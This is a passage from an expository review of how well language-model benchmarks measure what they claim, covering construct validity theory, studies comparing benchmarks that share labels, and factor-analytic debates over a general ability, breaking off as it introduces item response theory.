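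Cronbach and Meehl explain how to put rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. The square of the correlation between two sets of scores gives the share of the variation in one that the other can account for. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then, leaving aside random error, at least 16% (0.40²) of the variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 36% (0.60²) is a tentative lower limit for the share that does reflect creativity. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%.

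The range is wide, and its upper limit depends on the definition. If knowing arithmetic is part of what makes people creative, the 16% is relevant. Similarly, a high correlation between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark is a fault only if the evaluator's theory of reasoning implies that the two should be separate.

### Three accounts of construct validity

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid and asks which one suits language models.

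The oldest account is Cronbach and Meehl's, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things. They called the system of relations a nomological network, and its laws connect constructs with each other and with observable behaviour. Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam, but this could also mean that the test measures academic ambition. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity members' ratings of each other's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety would explain the pattern and academic ambition would not. A researcher could then be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety.

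Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, were more concerned with the conclusions people draw from scores. They defined validity as the strength of the argument for a particular interpretation and use of those scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1994) criticised the traditional view for neglecting the social consequences of using a test. The definition of validity that Shepard quotes from the American professional bodies belongs to Messick and Kane's tradition.

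Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a reasoning benchmark is valid only if models have an attribute of reasoning ability and score differently because they differ in it.

### The case for networks, and its weak points

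Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's account is too restrictive for research on language models. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow things such as addition or facts about Paris, but nothing as convincing for a complex capability like reasoning. If a valid test requires a real attribute, nobody can yet claim to measure a model's reasoning. Freiesleben objects that people use capability terms to describe and predict what models do, and the terms can be useful for that whether or not they name something inside the model. A defender of Borsboom could equate the capability with the behaviour, but this would give up the causal part of the account, because a model's behaviour on one test doesn't cause its behaviour on another.

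Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to justify conclusions from a score but offer little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them, and Freiesleben grants that the accounts may complement each other. He also argues that networks are easier to build for models than for people. Psychologists struggle to test the same participants on many constructs, whereas an evaluator can easily run another benchmark on the same model.

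Researchers usually begin by writing a benchmark. Freiesleben wants them to begin with a theory, and suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It puts narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. The work then has four steps:

1. List the tasks that make up reasoning and predict how reasoning relates to other abilities. For example, it should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.
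2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that the items represent the task, that the scores agree with those from another benchmark of the same task, and that they predict any real-world results people want to infer from them.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, and check whether it correlates with the other abilities as predicted.
4. If it does not, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

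The fourth step is difficult because the results don't show whether to revise the theory or the benchmarks. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which is unexpected under the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers are still learning how to design them. But the theory may well not fit models, because it describes people, and there is no clear reason why a language model that reasons well should also have a good working memory. He defends starting from the human theory by arguing that people will interpret "reasoning" as they do when they talk about each other.

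Borsboom argued that correlations, however large, are not enough to show what a test measures, because more than one property could fit the same pattern. A benchmark might have every correlation that the theory predicts for reasoning and still mostly measure how much worked-through argument the developers put in the training data. Freiesleben replies that if reasoning does cause the scores, the predicted correlations will follow, so they are at least a necessary condition for measuring reasoning. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that two tests of the same construct may hardly correlate if some second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

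Cronbach and Meehl recommend experiments as well as correlations. For example, a test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, and little if only the scores improve. An evaluator could similarly train a model on one reasoning benchmark, then test it on quite different reasoning tasks. The result would be much better evidence about causes than a table of correlations. It would not prove that reasoning is a single thing inside the model, but most benchmark users don't need to know whether it is.

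Other people also have to accept the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. People who disagree about whether recalling the right theorem counts as reasoning will have the same trouble agreeing on whether a mathematics benchmark measures reasoning.

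Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was supposed to measure, where its items came from, and how its designers scored the answers and defended their conclusions.

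| What the authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% concerned something whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely agree on. A contested definition is much better than none, because it at least tells readers which version of harmlessness is meant. Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) were meant to measure something with several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately.

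The 53.4% figure is a generous count of validity evidence. It includes authors who used real programming tasks, but also those who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential. Its percentages would also probably change somewhat with different reviewers. For the 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More fundamentally, the review covers only what authors wrote about their benchmarks. A benchmark may measure reasoning well even if its paper never defines the term, and a confident paragraph about validity does not make a benchmark valid. Checking whether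 a benchmark measures what it names requires comparing the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

### Comparing benchmarks that share a label

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two ways to check a test against other tests. Tests of the same construct should give similar results even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should give less similar results (discriminant validity). Researchers normally compare a new test with one that has already been validated, but AI has few if any such benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole groups of benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing.

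The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen were meant to measure capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 were meant to measure safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusal. Benchmark authors describe their aims in inconsistent terms, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks under shared labels themselves.

They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the typical one. On the other four, the ranking of models seemed to depend on whether they followed the answer format. For example, the prompt for the bAbI benchmark asked for one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions were about two-step routes and had two-word answers such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

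For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label generally produced similar rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't, and the correlations between two refusal benchmarks or two bias benchmarks were frequently near zero or negative.

However, the capability labels did badly on the discriminant check. Summarisation stood apart, but among the other capabilities, two benchmarks with the same label agreed no better on average than two with different labels. Knowing that a benchmark is labelled "reasoning" would not help predict whether its ranking of models will be closer to another reasoning benchmark's or to a knowledge benchmark's.

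Desai and colleagues also analysed the answers to individual questions on 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. They compared predictions based on a single estimated ability for each model with predictions based on a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect prediction.

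| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two refusal | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helped less when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge than when both tested reasoning. This is good evidence that the two labels do not mark a clear difference between existing benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge are inseparable in the models, partly because of the test conditions. The researchers told models to answer most multiple-choice questions with only a letter, and normally allowed five tokens (short fragments of text) for the reply. Models that could not reason privately before replying therefore had to answer logic puzzles from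 a law-school admission test immediately, which may have made the reasoning benchmarks poorer tests of reasoning. The sample also included only 30 questions from the MATH benchmark. Scores based on so few questions are noisy, which lowers their correlation with all other scores, including other reasoning scores.

The results did separate refusal from over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless requests that may look harmful. Designers introduced the second kind because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, and no other pair of concepts gained as much from being treated as separate abilities.

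But a single tendency to refuse could also produce an inverse relation by raising one score and lowering the other. The statistical model with one shared ability cannot represent this unless researchers first reverse one set of scores, as Desai and colleagues did when they compared capabilities with privacy and unsafe behaviour. Evaluators need to report refusal and over-refusal separately, but the two scores may still largely reflect one underlying tendency.

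### When the format matters more than the label

Campbell and Fiske also wanted to know whether tests agree merely because they use the same method. Desai and colleagues checked this for AI by estimating how well a shared label and a shared answer format each predicted the correlation between two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers that a language model graded. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for the label. When they distinguished only between answers that a language model graded and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and the label no longer helped predict the correlation.

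Format and label overlap so much in this group of benchmarks that the coefficients are hard to interpret. Language models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the second comparison is almost a comparison of refusal benchmarks with reasoning and comprehension benchmarks. Because capability labels distinguish benchmarks so poorly, format could look important even if it had little effect of its own. The most direct evidence comes from a single case, the one refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions. Its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks.

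The bias benchmarks provide a cleaner test, because several of them give separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measure gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found instead that scores from the same benchmark agreed better, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation between different benchmarks of the same bias was at most 0.28. A model that is biased about gender may well be biased about race too, but that would not explain why different benchmarks of the same bias agree so poorly. The benchmarks may define bias in different ways, or their design may affect the scores more than bias does.

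### A bias score that follows reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. Its accuracy score was the only bias measure reported at the launches of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

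Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ, a bias benchmark, were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. The correlations with reasoning were 0.15 larger on average (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). A developer might therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, without making it any less biased.

DecodingTrust-Fair had a similar problem with knowledge. It asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender, age and education, and it penalises differences in the predictions between groups. A model that knows more about inequality may therefore get a worse score. By contrast, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench was much closer to its own group of benchmarks than to any of the capabilities the researchers tried, so their check does not classify every safety benchmark as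 a capability benchmark.

This still doesn't show that BBQ measures reasoning. The bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that a benchmark can agree more with the reasoning benchmarks than with the bias benchmarks without agreeing closely with either. The reasoning benchmarks are also hard to distinguish from the knowledge benchmarks, so BBQ accuracy may depend on a more general capability. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but companies report it less often than accuracy.

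### What the correlations leave open

Safety benchmarks can be well designed and still agree only weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs. The signs do not have to correlate, and a doctor would not discard one because it failed to match the others. Bias may also have several distinct parts. A model could treat job applicants fairly but write stories full of stereotypes, and two sound benchmarks that each tested one of these behaviours would then give different results. What counts as safe also depends on the task, the user, the setting and the norms people apply. Similarly, Cronbach and Meehl argued that strong agreement between the items within a test supports validity only if the theory predicts it, and that it can even be evidence against validity.

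A weak correlation between two bias benchmarks is therefore a reason to compare their definitions of bias and read their items, as Desai and colleagues did for BBQ. Sometimes it will be best to keep both benchmarks and give them more specific names. Readers should not assume from a single score labelled "bias" that another bias benchmark would give a similar result.

The main patterns seem to hold for newer models as well as older ones. When Desai and colleagues split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released since, eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant with half as many models. However, the set included none of the strongest models of late 2026.

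Strong correlations are ambiguous too. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a much larger model will usually do better at almost everything. Benchmarks of quite different abilities could therefore rank the models in nearly the same order, just as a spelling test and a running race would both put teenagers ahead of toddlers. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of overall ability before comparing the benchmarks. They suggest that future studies do so, which might make reasoning and knowledge easier to tell apart.

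## Whether one general ability explains scores across benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. In July 2026, Zhu used a public leaderboard to compare scores on twelve benchmarks, which ranged from physics problems to simulated banking work. Every pair correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. If a single ability produces this pattern, evaluators could estimate that ability from almost any mixture of tests and use it to predict results on new ones. But scores can also rise together for other reasons, some of which would make these predictions unreliable.

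Psychologists have debated the same pattern in people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlated positively (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). He proposed that one latent variable, which he called g, accounted for this. His work led to the statistical method of factor analysis.

### From a table of scores to a factor

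The researcher starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Without this rescaling, a benchmark scored from 0 to 2,000 would outweigh one scored from 0 to 100. The researcher then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns.

The simplest factor model treats each score as the sum of two parts:

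z = λg + e

Here z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, g is the model's value on a factor that all the benchmarks share, and e is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including random error. The benchmark's loading, λ, is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. Researchers can't observe g, so they infer it from the correlations between benchmarks. They can do this because, if the equation holds, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

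Suppose twelve benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.79. One factor can reproduce these correlations if every loading is √0.79, or about 0.89. The factor then accounts for 79% of the variance in each benchmark, and the other 21% is specific to that benchmark.

Researchers usually also calculate the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance captured by one weighted combination of the benchmarks, on a scale where a single benchmark contributes 1 and all twelve contribute 12. When every correlation is 0.79, the first eigenvalue is

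1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69

which is 81% of the total variance. The remaining eleven are only 0.21 each. The 81% is slightly more than the factor's 79% because the combination, known as a principal component, also absorbs a little of the variation that is specific to each benchmark. In Zhu's real data, where some correlations were higher than others, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91.

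Even a table of random numbers has a largest eigenvalue, so researchers need a rule for deciding which factors to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep those with eigenvalues above 1, the amount that one benchmark contributes. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables of the same size and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would usually produce. With 96 rows and twelve columns, 95% of Zhu's random tables had a first eigenvalue below 1.79 and a second below 1.57. The first two eigenvalues of the real data were 9.53 and 0.91, so only the first passed. Other researchers add factors until they have accounted for a chosen share of the variance, or until another factor would not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

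These rules can give different results on the same data. Zhu found one factor with both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis, but four with the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula that balances fit against complexity. A researcher who keeps several factors must also choose how to divide the shared variance among them, since many divisions fit equally well. If the researcher requires the factors to be uncorrelated, the variance that a general factor would have explained can be spread across all of them.

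### A large factor without a general ability

A first component with 81% of the variance could arise without a general ability, because it is calculated only from correlations, and very different causes can produce the same correlations. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause it. Several theories of human intelligence accept the regularity but deny that a single capacity causes it. In one, separate abilities strengthen each other as a person develops. In another, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, each test draws on many small abilities, and two tests correlate because they share some of them.

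Thomson's idea shows how benchmarks can correlate strongly without one general ability. Suppose models differ in 100 unrelated abilities, all equally variable, and each benchmark score is the sum of 79 of them picked at random. Any two benchmarks will share about 62.4 abilities (79% of 79), so their correlation will be about 62.4/79, or 0.79. Twelve such benchmarks would have a first eigenvalue of roughly 9.69, the same as before, although no single ability supplies more than 1/79 of the variance in any score.

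The factor would still be useful because it would roughly measure a model's total across the 100 abilities. Scores on a new benchmark that also drew on 79 of them would correlate with that total at 0.89, but scores on one that drew on only five would correlate at 0.22. Someone who knew only the first twelve benchmarks could not tell whether a new task drew on many abilities or few, and the clinic's letter-routing might well draw on few.

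### Three factors, one factor, eight factors

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They kept three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). They concluded that the capabilities of language models are not a single thing. BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes, loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor, an early sign of the link that Desai and colleagues later found.

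Burnell and colleagues estimated three factors from 27 tasks using 29 models, which is a very small sample. A common index of how well the factors fit the data was 0.70, and it should be at least 0.90. They repeated the analysis with a method better suited to small samples and found three factors similar to the first ones. But the factors were correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so the study doesn't rule out a general factor underlying all three.

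Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between scores on twelve tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. They had expected to find four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge), but a statistical model with those four failed because it produced impossible negative variances. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably after they allowed extra correlations within three pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

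The stronger pattern in models doesn't necessarily mean that models have more general minds than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that models, unlike people, can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes scores more reliable and raises correlations. Test length isn't the whole explanation, because the average correlation was still 0.63 among the tests with at most 52 items. The tests in their study were also more alike than those in a full human battery, which would include spatial puzzles. They called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", partly because the scores might reflect what models had learned in training more than the ability to solve new problems.

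A single factor also appears in newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor.

By contrast, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks in their paper *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They named the factors after the tasks that loaded most heavily on them, with labels such as long-document comprehension and specialised domain knowledge. Their tasks were more varied than Ilić and Gignac's, but their method also tended to produce more factors. They used Kaiser's rule and required the factors to account for 85% of the variance. They also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, so their model could not include a general ability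 that affects all eight.

The eight factors were fairly stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, the same factors reappeared with little change. But some are weak. The highest loading of any task on the factor they named social and ethical judgment was 0.38, so the factor accounted for only about 14% of the variance in that task. They also compared their results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores correlated 0.73 with these ratings, but a plain average of the task scores correlated 0.86. A profile of eight skills can still show how two models with the same rating differ, which is mainly what Maimon and colleagues wanted it for. They present eight skills as a reasonable level of detail for these tasks and don't claim that eight is the correct number.

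The counts of one, three and eight therefore conflict less than they seem to, since each depends on the models, the tasks and the rule. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares rival structures on the same data, using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. It measures how far each structure's predicted correlations were from the real ones (a statistic called RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well each structure predicted held-back answers (AUC, where higher is better).

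| Assumed structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| An ability for each benchmark, with a general ability above them | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| An ability for each benchmark, freely correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus correlated ones for each benchmark | 0.04 | 0.77 |

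Hardy and colleagues favour a structure with one general ability plus an unrelated ability for each benchmark. It fitted the correlations well and had the smallest average prediction error. The most flexible structure fitted the correlations even better but predicted new answers badly, a sign that it had fitted noise. One general ability alone was not enough, since adding something specific to each benchmark raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95.

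Treating abilities as unrelated gave equally good predictions by that measure, but it can't explain why models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. It can predict further answers on the same benchmark without a general factor because an ability estimated from a model's answers there already includes whatever general strength the model has. The benchmark-specific part of an ability might be a narrower skill or familiarity with that benchmark's wording and format, and the table doesn't show which. Hardy and colleagues also found groups of questions whose answers were more alike than any of the six structures could explain.

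### The part that model size plays

Samples of models differ from samples of people in ways that matter for all these studies. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are lightly modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 people would. Models also vary widely in size. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, and Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in benchmark scores to size.

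Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns fitted five factors to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together, and model size could account for almost half the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.474). The 72% is not comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%, which is a share of all the variance, including the part specific to each test.

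Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each benchmark score from model size, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains some of the pattern, but models that do better than expected for their size on one task still tend to do so on others. Parameter count leaves out training data and computation, which are also part of scale, so scale may explain some of the remaining correlation too.

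To separate size from capability, Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, the capabilities influence scores, and each score has its own error. Scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, because scores on multiple-choice questions level off near chance at the bottom and near 100% at the top. When Kearns fitted this model, a single factor no longer dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that including size had shown the general factor to be illusory.

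Kearns's own comparisons don't support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size gave almost the same result, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three new factors still correlated with size. The structured model predicted scores on held-out tasks with a smaller average error than a method using principal components, but it was more accurate on only 12 of 19 tasks, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64).

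Treating size as a rival explanation to general ability also has a more basic problem, because size could raise scores by improving general ability. If it does, general ability should track size, and subtracting the effect of size removes part of what the evaluator wanted to measure. Finding that a factor tracks size shows where some of the differences between models come from, but not whether size affects scores through one ability or many.

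### Two verdicts on economic benchmarks

Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where 96 entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks. An entry is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid work or multi-step tool use: GDPval, two tests of customer-service agents, and Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests command-line work. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything that a general index does not, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

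All the usual checks pointed to one dominant factor. Zhu extracted three factors to calculate theYshare of common variance each explained, because a single factor would explain 100% by definition. The first factor explained 74.5%, and scores on it correlated with release date (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted the linear trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

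That fall of 14.9 points narrowly missed the 15 that Zhu had set in advance, but the near miss matters less than the uncertainty, because the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With one entry for each of 89 distinct models, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. The share rose to 91.8% when Zhu put the accuracy scores through an S-shaped transformation similar to the one that had broken up Kearns's dominant factor. These percentages depend so much on how the researcher prepares the data that small differences between them mean little.

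The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, because parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment for date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. That factor is not clearly economic, though, because a test of harder coding tasks (with a loading of 0.82) and a test of broad factual knowledge (0.69) also loaded most heavily on it.

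Zhu also hid some models' scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks, using either the models' average score or their scores on three factors. The average was a good predictor, accounting for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while the three factors accounted for 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks taken separately, and it did not depend on using exactly three factors. Surprisingly, the first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variation. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction. Explaining a large share of the variance evidently doesn't guarantee that a factor's scores are useful for prediction.

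The gain came from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and discourages extreme weights. Another method based on weighted sums gave nearly the same result. Zhu also tried two tree-based methods, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups, such as those above and below some score. With these, using three factors instead of the average increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree-based methods also predicted worse overall, and 96 entries may be too few for them. However, Zhu had not specified in the advance plan which method would count, so the positive result depends on a later choice.

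The results of the two tests are compatible because the tests set different conditions. Suppose two models have the same average, but one is stronger at coding and the other at academic questions. The average predicts the same Terminal-Bench score for both, while the factors can predict a higher score for the coding model. The factors can help in this way as long as models differ consistently. The four economic benchmarks would form a separate factor only if the variation they share, and the other eight lack, exceeded what random data produce in a sample of 96. The second eigenvalue of 0.91 is nearly 8% of the total variance, which is too little to pass that threshold but enough to contain useful information.

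Using three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, so the gain was not specific to economic benchmarks. Zhu's result is evidence that one number leaves out some differences between models, but not that economic benchmarks measure a separate capability. A stronger test, which Zhu did not run, would hide all four economic benchmarks at once, so that none could help predict another.

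For someone choosing a model, small differences in models' relative strengths may matter more than the dominant factor. Much of that factor separates newer models from older ones, so it is less useful for comparing two models released in the same month.

### What could make all the scores rise together

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, lists the cause of these correlations as an open question. Companies may improve each domain separately, perhaps by buying training data for mathematics, law and coding, and make sure that every release is better at all of them. If so, the correlations would reflect the companies' budgets and priorities. They might disappear if a company spent everything on coding, and they would be a poor guide to performance on tasks for which nobody had bought data.

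Tests of skills that developers probably haven't worked on can help check whether every gain comes from targeted work. Epoch AI has a benchmark of puzzles from a game it keeps secret, and models have still improved at it. Targeted work doesn't easily explain that improvement, but one game is little evidence, and the skills it requires may overlap with ones developers do train. A better test would be to train a model further in one domain and measure the change in all the others. If the gains spread widely, to tasks quite unlike the training material, it would be hard to argue that each skill improves only through separate work.

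Some kinds of training appear to raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling, with correlations of 0.44 and −0.50. Hardy and colleagues also report that training after the initial stage can move scores on different benchmarks in opposite directions. These results come from comparing existing models, which also differ in other ways, but a single ability could not produce them alone.

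Progress over time can also create correlations, because later models are better than early ones at everything. Comparing models from the same period reduces this effect. Krakauer did so with four benchmarks, and found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation developing beneath the general factor. But the later group contained only four models, so the first component had to account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were, and one unusual model could change the figure a great deal. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and the 79% in Zhu's larger and newer sample gives no sign that the general factor is disappearing.

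Subtracting a time trend, as Zhu did, can't show whether time is the real explanation. As Zhu acknowledges, newer models have better data and training methods, so the trend includes real improvement. If every company adopted a technique that improved models' general reasoning, the resulting rise in ability would look like an effect of time.

Scale is easier to isolate, since researchers can train models of several sizes on the same data, and models of the same size on different data. If scale were the only cause, scores should hardly correlate among models with the same parameters, data and computation. Kearns's analysis suggests that they would still correlate, because a correlation of 0.48 remained after subtracting the effect of parameter count. But this is a much weaker test than holding all three constant during training.

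Similar test formats probably contribute to the correlations in some studies. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, and Desai and colleagues found signs that format can affect rankings more than the capability a benchmark is supposed to measure. Format is less likely to explain Zhu's results, because the economic benchmarks, which involve long sequences of actions or finished pieces of work, correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. To measure the effect of format properly, evaluators could ask the same mathematics and history questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. If scores on different subjects in the same format correlated more strongly than scores on the same subject in different formats, much of the apparent general ability would be due to format.

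The remaining possibility is a real shared ability, and the case for it would be much stronger if researchers could identify it. Krakauer suggests looking for a mechanism that comes from the models' common architecture or from training them to predict text. Epoch AI mentions the length over which a model can keep its reasoning coherent. Researchers could test that idea by restricting this length in one model without changing anything else. If it is the shared cause, scores should fall most on the benchmarks with the highest loadings on the general factor, and least on those with the lowest. If Thomson's account is closer to the truth, no single restriction should have that effect, because each would remove only a few of the many abilities the benchmarks share.

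## Placing models and tasks on a single scale

An average score depends on how many easy and hard items a test contains. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical methods meant to correct for this by estimating each model's ability and each item's difficulty together, on one scale. Educational testers developed these methods for people, and exams that adapt to the candidate still use them. The simplest version assumes that a single ability underlies all the results, so it suits anyone who thinks the general factor in benchmark scores is real.

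### Estimating ability and difficulty together

If a model has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the one-parameter formula gives the probability of a correct answer as

exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

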